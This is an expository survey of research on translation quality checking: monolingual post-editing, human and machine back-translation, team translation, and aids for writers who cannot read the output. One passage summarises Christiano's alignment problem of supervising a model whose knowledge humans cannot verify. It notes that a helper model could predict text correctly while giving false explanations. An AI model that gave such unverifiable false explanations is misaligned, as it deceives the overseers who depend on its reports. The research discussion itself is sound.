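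Two features of the set-up bias the 23% in opposite directions. People who mark their own work know what they meant to write and may read that meaning into a sentence that doesn't express it, so another English speaker might have passed fewer bad sentences. But this judge had a reference translation, which a monolingual post-editor at work does not. Someone with only the edited English could not have noticed many of the errors this judge caught, and would probably have passed more of them.

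### One expert and one article

Schwartz and colleagues expected monolingual editors to do better on subjects they knew. In *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage*, Schwartz (2014) tried this with a French research paper about machine-translating a literary work. The editor knew the field but had no training or experience in French. For each of the 241 segments, the editor could use three drafts, two from statistical systems and one from a mainly rule-based system.

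The editor also labelled each segment with their confidence in it. Segments labelled below "confident" went to a bilingual editor, who checked, corrected or retranslated them. This is the triage in the paper's title, with a cheap or plentiful editor handling the easy sentences and a bilingual editor handling only the rest. A separate bilingual judge then scored the segments.

| Editor's label | Segments | Full meaning | Most of the meaning | Major error or many small ones |
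|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 209 | 202 | 6 | 1 |
| Needs verifying | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly unsure | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Completely unsure | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

All eight segments that the expert could not handle at all got full marks, which would be very odd if the judge had scored the expert's own attempts. Schwartz does not say explicitly when the scoring took place, but the bilingual editor had almost certainly repaired the flagged segments by then. The overall score of 95.9% fully correct therefore reflects two people's work. Only the 209 confident segments were the expert's work alone, and 202 of them (96.7%) were fully correct. The scores also don't show how many of the 32 flagged segments needed help.

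Four of the seven misses look wrong in English. The expert wrote "the profile of the player" where the French meant the reader, and "delivered in the state" for a phrase meaning "as is". The other two were garbled, one of them beginning "The text you have successfully reproduces faithfully". A reader who knew no French could see on a second look that something was wrong with these four. The fifth miss was a web address, which the judge seems to have marked down because the expert left out a stray space. The sixth used "the data" for "the work", which was imprecise but did little harm.

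The seventh miss was different. The French said that current machine translation techniques make it possible to produce translations of ever higher quality. The English said "Current machine translation (MT) techniques continue to improve." This is fluent, true and exactly what an expert in the field would expect to read, but it omits the clause about producing translations. The expert had three drafts, so either all three had dropped the clause or the expert cut it while tidying. The omission matters little in this paper, but an editor could lose an exception from a contract in the same way, and could not tell from knowledge of contracts that it was missing.

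These are the best results for monolingual post-editing in any of the experiments, but they come from one editor and one article translated between two closely related languages. Schwartz also had no bilingual scores for the raw drafts, so it is unclear how much the expert improved them.

### The same editors with and without the source

An editor who doesn't know Russian differs from a professional translator in many other ways, so to isolate the value of the source text, experimenters have had the same people edit with and without it. Hans Krings did this with groups of translators, using older machine translation systems. In *Repairing Texts*, he challenged the idea that companies could save a lot of money by having monolingual staff correct machine translations.

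*Community-based post-editing of machine-translated content* (Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien, 2013) reports a small pilot with eight users of a support forum for Norton security software, four German and four French. The volunteers corrected statistical machine translations of English forum posts, some with the English and some without. An evaluator for each language rated every segment before and after editing.

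| Segments whose accuracy | German, without source | German, with source | French, without source | French, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 43% | 56% | 67% | 64% |
| Got worse | 28% | 20% | 15% | 11% |

The English text helped the Germans noticeably. For the French, it made almost no difference to how often accuracy improved, although slightly fewer segments got worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the French volunteers may have known the products better, or that their English didn't help them get more from the posts. Other explanations are possible, because the volunteers edited different posts in the two conditions and the evaluators knew which posts belonged to which condition. One German, who reported weak English and who improved accuracy less often than the other three, dropped out after the tasks without the source, which probably widened the gap between the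 Germans' results with and without the English text.

The evaluators could learn little from an edit's fluency about whether the editor had understood the post. One forum user had written "Thats what I was after", which the machine turned into a German fragment meaning roughly "That, what I after". Three volunteers left the fragment unchanged. The fourth replaced it with a German sentence meaning "At least that's what I thought", which scored full marks for fluency and comprehensibility and zero for accuracy. Any German reader would have noticed that the fragment was incomplete, but only someone with the English post could tell that the edited sentence was wrong.

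*Monolingual post-editing* (Nitzke, 2016) reports the better-controlled experiment. In 2012, twelve professional translators and twelve translation students worked on six short English texts. Each person translated two into German from scratch, corrected Google's drafts of two others while able to see the English, and corrected drafts of the last two without it. Nitzke rotated the texts across these conditions so that an easy text could not favour one of them, then counted errors in the finished German.

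| Average errors per text | Draft only | Draft and source | Translated from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content errors | 2.23 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Surface errors, such as grammar and spelling | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.47 |

Without the English source, the edited texts were as good on the surface as before but had about seven times as many content errors. All 24 participants could read English and had at least some training in translation, so a lack of language or skill does not explain the difference. Nitzke found no significant correlation between experience and the number of content errors when the source was missing. Some participants tried to recreate the English by running the German draft back through Google Translate, and half the sessions involved no online research.

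The translators often made up claims and stated them confidently. One English text said that Sudan's government included a minister charged with crimes against humanity, but a translator's German version said that the government had been invited to a ministerial meeting on crimes against humanity. Another text explained that hunter-gatherer societies rarely support full-time leaders or bureaucrats, and a translator wrote that they rarely have tourist guides and office workers. A reader would probably query the tourist guides because they are absurd, but the sentence about the ministerial meeting is plausible enough that it could appear in a newspaper.

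### Drafts that no longer look broken

In these older drafts, a student who distrusted every badly written sentence would have suspected nearly all the mistranslations. Koponen and Salmi found that 90 of their 120 raw Finnish sentences had the wrong meaning, and all but three of those also had language errors.

That habit would work far less well with drafts from neural systems and language models. The evidence is indirect, because comparable tests of monolingual post-editing on such drafts are hard to find. Yamada (2019) repeated an earlier experiment on student post-editing with the same source text, but replaced the statistical draft with a neural one from Google. The students, who could read the source, produced translations with fewer errors than before but corrected a smaller share of the errors in the draft. Professional translators in an experiment described in *Evaluating Neural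 MT post-editing*, on the blog of the translation company RWS, also said neural errors were fewer but harder to spot. If people with the source in front of them miss a larger share of the errors, people without it are unlikely to do better. Similarly, when Xiao and colleagues tested museum visitors on errors written with language models, those without good Spanish did not notice wrong meanings.

Suppose ten sentences in a 100-sentence neural draft have the wrong meaning, but eight of those ten read perfectly well. A monolingual editor who repaired every visible error would fix only the other two. The result would be much more accurate than the Finnish students' articles, but nearly all of the accuracy would have come from the machine. The eight remaining errors would look just like the correct sentences around them.

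Better grammar in a draft makes errors harder to notice, but less so for subject experts than for other editors, because experts can also object to a smooth sentence that is false or implausible. But experts know what is usually true of the subject, and a source text may say something unusual. Schwartz's triage also depends more on the editor's doubts when drafts are better, since a segment reaches the bilingual editor only if something about it seems uncertain.

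### When nobody can read the source

In all of these experiments, someone had a correct translation or could read the original, so the researchers could find out what the editors had missed. Without either, a mistake can go unnoticed, as in a century-old joke about Captain Cook's men. They supposedly asked a local man the name of an animal and wrote down his answer, with no way to check which question he thought he was answering. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, Cordella and Cappelli (2026) use this apocryphal story to name the "kangaroo effect", in which a word becomes attached to the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

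In *"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) uses an invented case of this kind to pose a problem about supervising AI. In it, people have plenty of English text and plenty of Klingon text, but no translations between them and no bilingual speakers. A language model trained on both becomes fluent in both, and has presumably learned much of what it would need to translate, or at least to explain a Klingon phrase and flag any uncertainty. The problem is how to train it to do that as well as it can.

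Training on human preferences does not solve this problem, because people who know no Klingon can only choose the English they like best. Another proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Suppose they disagree about whether the word *qapla* means "great success" or "minor success". The evidence consists of small hints in many Klingon sentences, and the debaters would have to agree on what the rest of a sentence means before they could use the hint in it. Breaking the disagreement into simpler questions may therefore not make it easier to judge.

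Christiano sketches a possible way round this. A second model, the helper, explains Klingon phrases in English. A person uses these explanations to predict the next word in a piece of Klingon, and the trainers adjust the helper to improve the predictions. The trainers can check these predictions against the Klingon text, even though they have no direct way to check the explanations. The person then uses the same helper to judge proposed translations.

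A reader of the post pointed out that the helper could lead to a correct prediction while explaining the text falsely. If the next word in a list of fruit is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could give that word away, or say that the text is about a spiky fruit that people put on pizza. Christiano calls the scheme a "vague hope", partly because it needs some way to favour honest explanations over others that predict equally well, and nobody knew how to do that. Christiano also thinks hiring better-informed people would not solve the general problem, since future models will have knowledge that no person has. A company whose model recommends a business plan based on its intuition would have to trust that intuition or not use it.

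Animal communication is a real case of a source language that no one can read. Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory of how translation might work without any paired texts, even where the two sides differ in subject and structure. That leaves open how anyone would know whether a whale translator worked. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, illustrate the difficulty with a text in Santali, an Indian language, and three fluent English versions. One is about a religion, one about a railway line in Patna and one about children and wild animals. The source is an article on the railway, but a reader could not tell that from the English.

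Their answer is a shuffle test. The translator works on each turn of a conversation without seeing the others. A judge then compares the translated turns in their true order with the same turns shuffled, and picks the more coherent version. If the translations reflect what was said, questions should come before their answers, and the judge should usually pick the true order. If the translator is making things up, the turns should be unconnected, and the judge should pick the true order only about half the time.

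For a translation $T$ with $k$ turns, the score is

$$S(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{k!-1}\sum_{\pi \neq \mathrm{id}} \rho(T, T_\pi)$$

where $T_\pi$ is the translation with its turns in the order $\pi$, the sum runs over every order except the true one, and $\rho$ is 1 if the judge finds the shuffled version more plausible and 0 otherwise. Four turns have 23 wrong orders. If the judge prefers the true order to 20 of them, the score is 20/23, or 0.87. The number of orders grows very fast, so Paradise and colleagues sample ten, and show each pair twice with the positions swapped because language models tend to favour whichever version comes first.

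The system must translate turn by turn. A system given the whole conversation could invent a coherent story, and its turns would be in a sensible order whatever the whales had said. The test also needs a good judge, and Paradise and colleagues used the language model GPT-5. On paragraphs from English Wikipedia articles, it picked the true order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for the older GPT-3.5.

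Paradise and colleagues could not try the test on whales, because there was no translator to test and no correct translation to compare against, so they used languages that do have translations. Fifteen language models translated the openings of 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little online text. The researchers then compared the shuffle scores with scores from a model that could see the English version of each article. The correlation was 0.54 for single articles. When scores were averaged over articles, it rose to 0.96 across the fifteen translators and 0.86 across the ten languages. On ten artificial languages that GPT-5 designed to be unlike human ones, the averaged correlations were 0.78 and 0.94, respectively. The test therefore ranks translators well over many texts, but it is much weaker evidence about any one text.

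A low score does not prove that a translator is bad. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows whose calls mean "I'm here. Where are you?", over and over. A perfect translation of their calls would score about 0.5, because the order of the calls makes no difference. A high score can also mislead. If every turn began with a number that increased from one turn to the next, a system that translated only the numbers would get a perfect score, though anyone who read its output would notice the problem.

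The test also misses errors that do not disturb the order. Neither the wrong "after" in the tablet leaflet nor a consistent kangaroo error would make the sentences read better in another sequence. If a whale translator always wrote "squid" where the whales meant "shark", its conversations might still run sensibly from greeting to dive to return. Paradise and colleagues also argue mathematically that, while translators are still poor, recordings can teach a system almost as much as experiments that play sounds to the animals, at a fraction of the cost. But their proof concerns whatever score the researchers choose to optimise, and a system that optimised the shuffle score could still write "squid" for "shark". For cases where the shuffle test falls short, they suggest adding observations such as where the animals were and what they were eating, which might show that there had been no squid.

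## Back-translation by people: how it works and what it misses

A client who orders a questionnaire in Ukrainian may not read Ukrainian, but plenty of other people do. In back-translation, one of them translates the questionnaire back into English, and the client compares the result with the original. Software can also produce the return translation, but the method developed with human translators, and health researchers still hire them for it.

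### A questionnaire goes out and comes back

The fullest version of the procedure comes from clinical trials, where drug companies put the same questions about pain or mood to patients in many countries. *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool* (Tyupa, 2011) summarises ten steps that a task force of health researchers recommended in 2005. After some preparation, two translators independently translate the English questionnaire, and one of them or a third person merges the two versions. Two more translators, who have not seen the original, translate the merged version back into English. A reviewer compares both back-translations with the original and discusses any differences with whoever merged the translations, who either defends the wording or changes it. The project team then compares back-translations from several languages, so that every country's version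 handles a problem the same way. A few patients try out the questionnaire, and the remaining steps are final corrections, proofreading and a report.

The back-translators must not see the original, because they would then know what wording to expect. One item in Tyupa's material was "Have you felt very restless?", for which the Ukrainian translator chose *zanepokoyennia*, literally "a feeling of unrest". One back-translator made this "significant anxiety" and the other "very concerned". Anyone who had seen the English would probably have written "restless". The reviewer thought that neither version meant "restless" and asked for a closer synonym. The translator insisted that the Ukrainian was right, and a reviewer who reads only English cannot check such a claim.

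Projects differ in who compares the back-translation with the original. In the Portuguese project behind *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Validation of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards*, a research methodologist and a health professional did this with all the translators. *Protocol for translation and cross-cultural adaptation of diagnostic questionnaires for pediatric disorders*, for a Brazilian version, assigns the comparison to three specialist doctors, who grade each item as unchanged, slightly changed, greatly changed or completely changed. The doctors presumably read Portuguese, so they could have compared the translation with the English directly.

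### Guam, 1970

Researchers used back-translation before it had a standard form. In the early 1960s, one researcher could not find anybody in Laos who could translate English into Lao, so he or she had the text translated from English into Thai and then Lao, and back again through Thai, and compared the two English versions. The psychologist Richard Brislin made the method famous. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, had 94 bilingual students at the University of Guam translate or back-translate six essays. Between them they spoke ten languages besides English, most of them from Pacific islands. Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, describes the experiments in detail and argues for abandoning the method.

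Brislin and another rater compared the back-translated essays with the originals, looking only at the English, and noted every difference that might change the meaning. They largely agreed on which essays had many errors, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.93. They agreed less on what the errors were. Whichever rater listed fewer errors had included only 51% to 64% of those the other listed.

Other raters, who spoke Chamorro or Palauan, compared some of the translations directly with the English. Their error counts correlated at 0.58 with the counts from the back-translations, so one count accounted for only about a third of the variation in the other. Brislin also asked people to read a translation and answer questions about it. Their number of mistakes had practically no correlation (−0.02) with the number of errors in the back-translation. Brislin thought the questions might have been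 too easy to separate good translations from bad ones.

A later test went better. Six students translated a 33-item psychological questionnaire into Chamorro and back into English over three rounds. Brislin let them change the original English wherever it would not translate, which he called decentering. Eighty bilingual students, in four groups, then answered the questionnaire in English, in Chamorro or in a mixture of the two, and the groups' average scores all fell between 13.95 and 14.45. Translating the 551-word questionnaire had taken more than 200 hours of work, or over twenty minutes a word.

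Brislin did not think back-translation was enough. Playing a recording of the questionnaire to ten Chamorro speakers had revealed errors that were not visible in the back-translations, and he agreed with a colleague that a researcher "cannot depend solely" on the technique. His recommended procedure included a trial with speakers of the target language, a critical reading by a bilingual and, finally, a comparison of bilinguals' answers in both languages. Coulthard finds four procedures in the 1970 article, so a researcher who reports translating "according to Brislin" might have used any of them.

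### Why researchers and ethics boards wanted it

Researchers write most medical questionnaires in English. Adapting one is quicker and cheaper than writing a new one for each country, as Bundgaard and Brøgger (2018) explain in *Don't Fix Bad Translations*, and it lets researchers compare countries. The comparison is sound only if differences in the answers come from the patients and not from the wording. A research team that works in many languages cannot read most of its questionnaires, but it can read the back-translations and keep them as evidence that somebody checked the translations.

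Psychologists and sociologists developed these methods, and health researchers adopted them. *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures*, a set of guidelines from 1993, drew on both disciplines and recommended back-translation for making the versions equivalent. *Instrument translation process*, a 2004 review by Maneesriwongul and Dixon, covered 47 studies that had translated health instruments, 38 of which had used back-translation. International marketing surveys relied on it almost as heavily. Ethics committees may also have to approve documents in languages their members don't read. A translator quoted by Bundgaard and Brøgger reports that these committees often require a back-translation for medical work.

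According to Coulthard, back-translation is attractive because it gives people who know one language control over work in many. Dept, in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, calls this control "illusory". He co-founded a company that checks survey translations by other methods, so he has a commercial interest, but his examples are easy to follow. One survey question asked how successful the police were at catching people who commit "house burglaries". The literal Slovak version covered houses but not flats, and a back-translation would have returned "house burglaries" and looked correct.

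### The bucket and the pipe

A French-speaking doctor who found *après* in the back-translation of the tablet leaflet would know that something was wrong, but not who had made the mistake. The English leaflet might wrongly say "after", or it might correctly say "before" and the back-translator might have slipped. Back-translation introduced errors in this way on Guam, where one set of Palauan translations had the fewest errors when raters compared it directly with the English, but a very poor back-translation. Brislin concluded that the translation was good and the back-translator had made the errors.

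A back-translation can also mislead when it matches the original, and one idiom shows both problems. Suppose an English novel contains the sentence "The old man kicked the bucket in March", meaning that he died. A careless translator writes *Le vieil homme a donné un coup de pied dans le seau en mars*, and French readers think he literally kicked a bucket. A good translator writes *Le vieux a cassé sa pipe en mars*, using a French idiom for dying that literally means "broke his pipe".

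| French version | Back-translator who sticks to the words | Back-translator who writes natural English |
|---|---|---|
| *a donné un coup de pied dans le seau* (wrong) | "kicked the bucket": the error goes unnoticed | "kicked the bucket": the error goes unnoticed |
| *a cassé sa pipe* (right) | "broke his pipe": a false alarm | "kicked the bucket" or "died": no alarm |

The wrong version comes back matching the original whichever way the back-translator works, unless they happen to choose a different word, such as "pail". The good version comes back as a puzzling remark about a pipe, so a client who trusts the comparison might ask the translator to restore the word "bucket".

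Brislin foresaw much of this in 1970. Two translators may share the same inexact pairing, such as Spanish *amigo* and English "friend", and apply it in both directions. A skilled back-translator may make sense of a bad translation. The translation may also keep the grammar of the original, which makes it easy to turn back into English but useless for questioning people who know only the other language. A back-translation into English also hides anything that English does not mark. Many languages have a formal and an informal "you", and as Dept notes, both come back as "you" even if the questionnaire addresses elderly patients like children.

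### Should the back-translator repair a bad translation?

The table suggests that back-translators should write natural English, since that avoids the false alarm about the pipe. But a back-translator who tidies up the language also hides mistakes in the translation. *Don't Fix Bad Translations* describes how one co-author was asked to translate a Danish patient questionnaire into English, without any explanation. The Danish had an error equivalent to "whether the information was credibility". Translators are normally supposed to write "credible", but that would have hidden an error in the version that patients were going to read.

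To see how professionals handle this, Bundgaard and Brøgger analysed 18 discussions from two online translators' forums between 2003 and 2016. Many participants said that a back-translation should be literal, even word for word, and one warned colleagues against the temptation to improve it. Another admitted to turning a barely comprehensible text into good English, then adding a note that the text was worse than the back-translation suggested. Guidance also varies. Bundgaard and Brøgger argue for literal back-translation, while the World Health Organization's guideline called for "conceptual and cultural equivalence and not linguistic equivalence". The 2005 task force left the choice to the project manager. The company that supplied Tyupa's questionnaires asked for literal versions of general items, such as instructions, and freer versions of items about feelings.

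The study draws on forum posts, which come from people who like to post, and many of its quotations come from two long discussions, so it shows what kinds of confusion exist rather than how common they are. Back-translation itself is common. In a 2015 forum poll, half of 1,301 translators said someone had asked them to do it.

Literal wording with notes seems the best compromise. The back-translator could write "broke his pipe" and note that this is a normal French idiom for dying, or write "kicked the bucket" and note that the French refers to an actual bucket. But the client is then relying on a bilingual's opinion of the translation, which the comparison was supposed to replace, so it would be simpler to ask the bilingual for that opinion directly.

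Some clients also undermine the test. Translators on the forums described clients who wanted them to change a back-translation until it used the same words as the original, which would have made every questionnaire look perfect. Other translators suspected that an assignment was a back-translation, but the agency would not confirm it. One participant had noticed that colleagues doing the forward translation are more literal when they know it will be back-translated, and another admitted that he might do so too. Back-translation therefore encourages overly literal wording, which is the kind of problem it is worst at catching.

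### How many alarms are real?

A client with a list of differences needs to know how many of them point to errors. Let $e$ be the share of items that contain an error, $d$ the share of those errors that the comparison flags, and $f$ the share of correct items that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are real errors is then

$$\frac{e\,d}{e\,d + (1-e)\,f}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the comparison flags 60% of errors and 20% of correct items. In a set of 1,000 items, the share of flagged items that are real errors depends heavily on how good the translation was.

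| Items with an error | Errors flagged | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 120 | 140 | 56% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 190 | 14% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 198 | 3% |

More than half the flags are worth following up when the translator is weak, but when the translator is very good, the client has to go through 204 queries to find six errors. Each false alarm could also lead the client to replace a good wording with a worse one. This supports part of Coulthard's argument that Brislin developed the method for amateurs with limited English, and that it detects poor language skills rather than measuring the quality of a translation.

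Tyupa reports figures from 37 health questionnaires with 1,321 items, which a British company had translated into Ukrainian for drug companies. The reviewers raised queries about 43% of the items, and the discussions led to changes in 10%, so about three-quarters of the queried items stayed the same. The remaining quarter is only a rough guide to how many queried items contained real errors, because some changes may have been matters of taste and a translator can successfully defend a mistake. The figures also don't measure how many errors remained in the items that nobody queried.

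### The same texts, a different list of errors

Dorothée Behr, a survey methodologist at the German research institute GESIS, looked for those hidden errors in the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. The survey's organisers had commissioned back-translations, compared them with the original and documented the results. In *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), Behr had other people repeat the comparison on the same pairs of texts. They did not consistently detect the same supposed flaws. The errors reported to a client therefore depend partly on who compares the texts, as was also the case on Guam.

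Behr then had native speakers check the translations directly. Back-translation had found some real problems, but it had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give an example of each.

| Original | Back-translation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Charities' "campaigning" | "election campaigning" | Real error found |
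| "downhearted and depressed" | "low and depressed" | Error missed |
| "a club, society or an association" | "an association, a collective or a federation" | False alarm |

In the first case the German had *Wahlkampf*, which means an election campaign, and anyone comparing the English versions could see that a charity's campaign was unlikely to mean that. The missed error involved the German word *depressiv*, which suggests the illness more than an everyday low mood. English uses "depressed" for both, so the back-translation matched the original. Behr counted a problem as hidden if the native speakers found it but the back-translation didn't reveal it. Native speakers also disagree with one another, so different checkers would have produced a somewhat different count.

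Sometimes the problem is in the original text. Ozolins, Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research*, examined the back-translation of questionnaires for cancer patients in Australia who did not speak English. They found that translating an item well depended on the translator and the researcher both knowing what it was for, and on someone noticing ambiguities in the English. Back-translation cannot supply that knowledge. Tyupa's material includes the heading "patient assessment", which could mean an assessment by the patient or of the patient. The Ukrainian translator chose the first meaning. One back-translator wrote "patient's evaluation of state of health" and the other "assessment of patient condition". Tyupa thinks a reviewer need not worry, because every version is mainly about an assessment. That seems too relaxed, since a form has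 to make clear who should fill it in.

Ozolins and colleagues recommend including translation experts in the research team from the start and describing the translation process in published reports, which many studies fail to do. Researchers can also tell translators what each item is meant to measure. *Principles of good practice for concept definition in the context of translation* (Arnold, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) offers guidance on writing such explanations for clinical questionnaires. A translator who had an explanation of "patient assessment" would not have needed to guess what it meant.

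### What its defenders see in it

Tyupa accepts that translating a text twice will change it, and thinks it is wrong to use back-translation to look for a perfect match. He draws on cognitive linguistics, which treats meaning as something people form in their minds and negotiate with one another, not as something fixed in the words. The author, the translator and the back-translator will each connect "restless" with slightly different ideas, so a difference between the two English versions is a reason for the reviewer to talk to the translator. The reviewer might ask what behaviour the translator would call *zanepokoyennia*, and describe what an English speaker would call restless.

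One of these conversations improved an item. "I am less productive than I could be" came back with "efficiently" in one version and "effectively" in the other, and the reviewer and translator agreed that the Ukrainian word was too far from "productive". In another item, "self-conscious" came back as "embarrassed" and "uncomfortable". Tyupa points out that both are part of what "self-conscious" means, so the reviewer should ask the translator how prominent those meanings are in the Ukrainian before calling it an error. Asking the translator is a reasonable way to handle flagged wording, but it doesn't help with errors that the back-translation fails to reveal.

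Several translators on the forums that Bundgaard and Brøgger studied defended back-translation, saying it had uncovered problems that an ordinary check had missed, including errors in the original. This may be because someone who checks a translation against its source knows what it should say and can read that meaning into an unclear sentence. The back-translator sees only the translation, just as the patients who answer the questionnaire will. In the ten-step procedure, patients also try out the questionnaire afterwards, so they may catch errors that back-translation missed. Most of the damage that critics describe comes from projects that stop after comparing the original English with the back-translation.

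### Putting the experts around one table

The main alternative does not translate the text back into the source language. The European Social Survey developed a method with five parts: translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two translators each draft a translation, or divide the questionnaire between them. They then compare possible wordings with other team members and reach a final decision on each item. After that, the researchers test the questionnaire and record what they decided and why. For Behr and Hanke, the most important difference from back-translation is that the team judges the translation in the target language. A team member can object, for example, that *depressiv* sounds like a diagnosis.

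Behr and Hanke complained in 2019 that survey researchers preferred team translation without much evidence that it was better. Some evidence came from an experiment by Epstein and colleagues (2015), who adapted a health education questionnaire and concluded that an expert committee added value but back-translation did not. In 2023, Behr and Michael Braun published their own comparison, an English–German case study (GESIS, *Dr. Dorothée Behr*). Both methods started from the same draft translations of questions from an international social survey. The drafts contained 29 problems, such as mistranslations and awkward wording. Team translation removed all of them, while back-translation left 22.

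The effect on the survey's results was much smaller. Behr and Braun put 15 items to web respondents in both versions, and five drew significantly different answers. Only one of those differences clearly came from an error that back-translation had left in place. Respondents often seem to understand what a clumsy question is meant to ask. Still, the researchers could not have known in advance which of the 22 problems would matter, and relying on such luck would be riskier with a leaflet about medicines. This was also only one experiment with one language pair. Behr and Hanke had warned beforehand that the result of such a comparison might depend more on the people involved than on the method.

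Coulthard's trials show how much the results depend on the translators. In the first, two expert translators each translated a questionnaire into Portuguese and then worked towards a common version. A back-translation of an early draft found no new problems and missed many the translators had already discussed. The second trial, with a simpler procedure, failed because one of the translators turned out not to be an expert, or at least did not work like one. Coulthard takes this as further proof that projects need expert translators. It is also a problem for his proposal, because a client who cannot read Portuguese has to choose the experts without being able to judge their work. Back-translation gives such a client at least some warning that a translator is bad.

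### AI joins the procedure

In *Use of AI within COA linguistic validation and eCOA migration processes*, a working group of health-outcomes specialists makes recommendations on where AI might fit into these procedures (McKown, Arnold and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers questionnaires for clinical trials, for which the guidelines still recommend at least one back-translation. The group screened 553 abstracts and found no published study that met its criteria, so it turned to conference presentations and other work that its members knew about.

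In one of these studies, Casale and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, to compare back-translations with the originals. It classified each item's back-translation as identical, equivalent or in need of review, and described possible problems. On a sample of about 1,000 words, it did better than human translators with more than five years' experience, but Casale and colleagues wanted more tests before large-scale use.

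McKown and colleagues also surveyed people who own, commission or translate such questionnaires. Fifty of the 100 they approached replied, but neither of the two regulators did. For the languages that trials commonly need, 82% thought AI partly capable of accurate translation and 6% thought it fully capable. For rarer languages, the figures fell to 47% and 4%. Respondents had the least faith in AI's ability to interview patients about whether they had understood the questions, and 42% thought it could not do this at all. They answered in late 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than today's. McKown and colleagues conclude from the studies they found that a person should stay involved, and want patients to remain at the centre of the process.

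Software could make the comparison step more consistent, since it can apply the same criteria to every item, unlike the people in Behr's study. But a model, like a person, would need the French text to find the "kicked the bucket" error, because the phrase is the same in both English texts.

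## Machine-made aids for people who cannot read the translation

A doctor who writes instructions in English for a patient who reads only Chinese is in the opposite position to a monolingual post-editor. The doctor knows what the text should say but can't read or correct the machine's translation. The doctor can send it, reword the English and try again, or find someone who reads Chinese. Researchers call this outbound translation and have tested several kinds of software that might help the writer decide.

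### How the aids work

Suppose an English pharmacist writes "Take one tablet two hours before the meal" and the French translation wrongly has *après*, "after".

The most familiar aid is machine back-translation, in which software replaces the human back-translator. The pharmacist pastes in the French and gets "two hours after the meal" within seconds.

Quality estimation software reads the English and the French together and predicts how a human evaluator would rate the translation. The pharmacist sees a number, or a label such as "retains most of the meaning", with no indication of what is wrong. Other such software highlights the words that are probably wrong, often in different colours for minor and serious errors. It might highlight *après*, but a pharmacist who knows no French wouldn't know what the word means. Some tools therefore trace the suspect word back to the English and highlight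 "before" instead.

A newer aid asks questions. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, describe a system that starts by having a language model list the separate facts in the source sentence. A second program discards any fact that contradicts the sentence. A language model then writes questions about the facts that remain, such as "When should the patient take the tablet?", and answers each question twice, once from the original English and once from a back-translation. Here the answers would be "two hours before the meal" and "two hours after the meal". The pharmacist can compare the answers, or the software can turn them into a score:

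$$\text{AskQE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(a_i, b_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two answers to question $i$, and $D$ measures how similar they are.

### More confidence, same quality

Back-translation can make people more confident in a translation without improving it. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) showed 52 English speakers screenshots of web forms with a message filled in, such as a special request to a hotel. The participants had to convey the message in Czech or Estonian using a neural translation system, and could reword the English as often as they liked. The researchers varied which aids appeared: back-translation, highlighting of English words that had probably caused errors, and suggested paraphrases. Participants rated their confidence in each final translation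 from 1 to 5, and native speakers of Czech or Estonian rated its quality on the same scale.

Across 2,486 completed tasks, back-translation raised people's confidence by 0.6 points but did not significantly change translation quality. With back-translation alone, confidence averaged 4.15 and quality 4.24. With the highlights alone, confidence averaged 2.84 and quality 4.13. The correlation between confidence and quality across all tasks was only 0.14.

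The highlights were unreliable, so participants may have been right to feel less sure when they saw them. The translations were mostly good already, which left little room for improvement. The participants' rewordings suggest that quality also stayed the same because some changes improved the translation and others made it worse. One person wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech translation had "Englishman". Changing the text to "English language" fixed it. Another person replaced "has expired" with "out of date", and the new translation wrongly described an identity document as obsolete.

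When participants with only back-translation reworded a message, the translation matched their typed English better, by 0.33 points on average, but the new English matched the message on the form less well, by 0.24 points. The net gain of 0.10 points was not significant. Zouhar and colleagues think the raters may have counted harmless rewording as a change of meaning. Even so, someone who keeps rewording until the back-translation looks right can end up with a good translation of a slightly different message.

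Speed may affect confidence too. Participants trusted a fast Czech system as much as a slower one that produced better translations, perhaps because they could try more wordings in less time.

### Doctors and discharge instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested 65 doctors who knew no Chinese on 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, which Google Translate had put into Chinese. The doctors decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with an aid. For 35 of them the aid was a back-translation, also from Google Translate, and for the other 30 it was a quality estimation label. The researchers asked them to ignore legal worries and to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient.

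Three bilingual doctors had judged whether each translation was adequate and how dangerous its errors were. The researchers then scored the participants' decisions by confidence, adding points for correct decisions and subtracting them for wrong ones, so a confident mistake lost the most points. Quality estimation raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, which was not significant.

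On the dangerous sentences, however, back-translation did much better. These are some of the results.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy and the drugs to take for it | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
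| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
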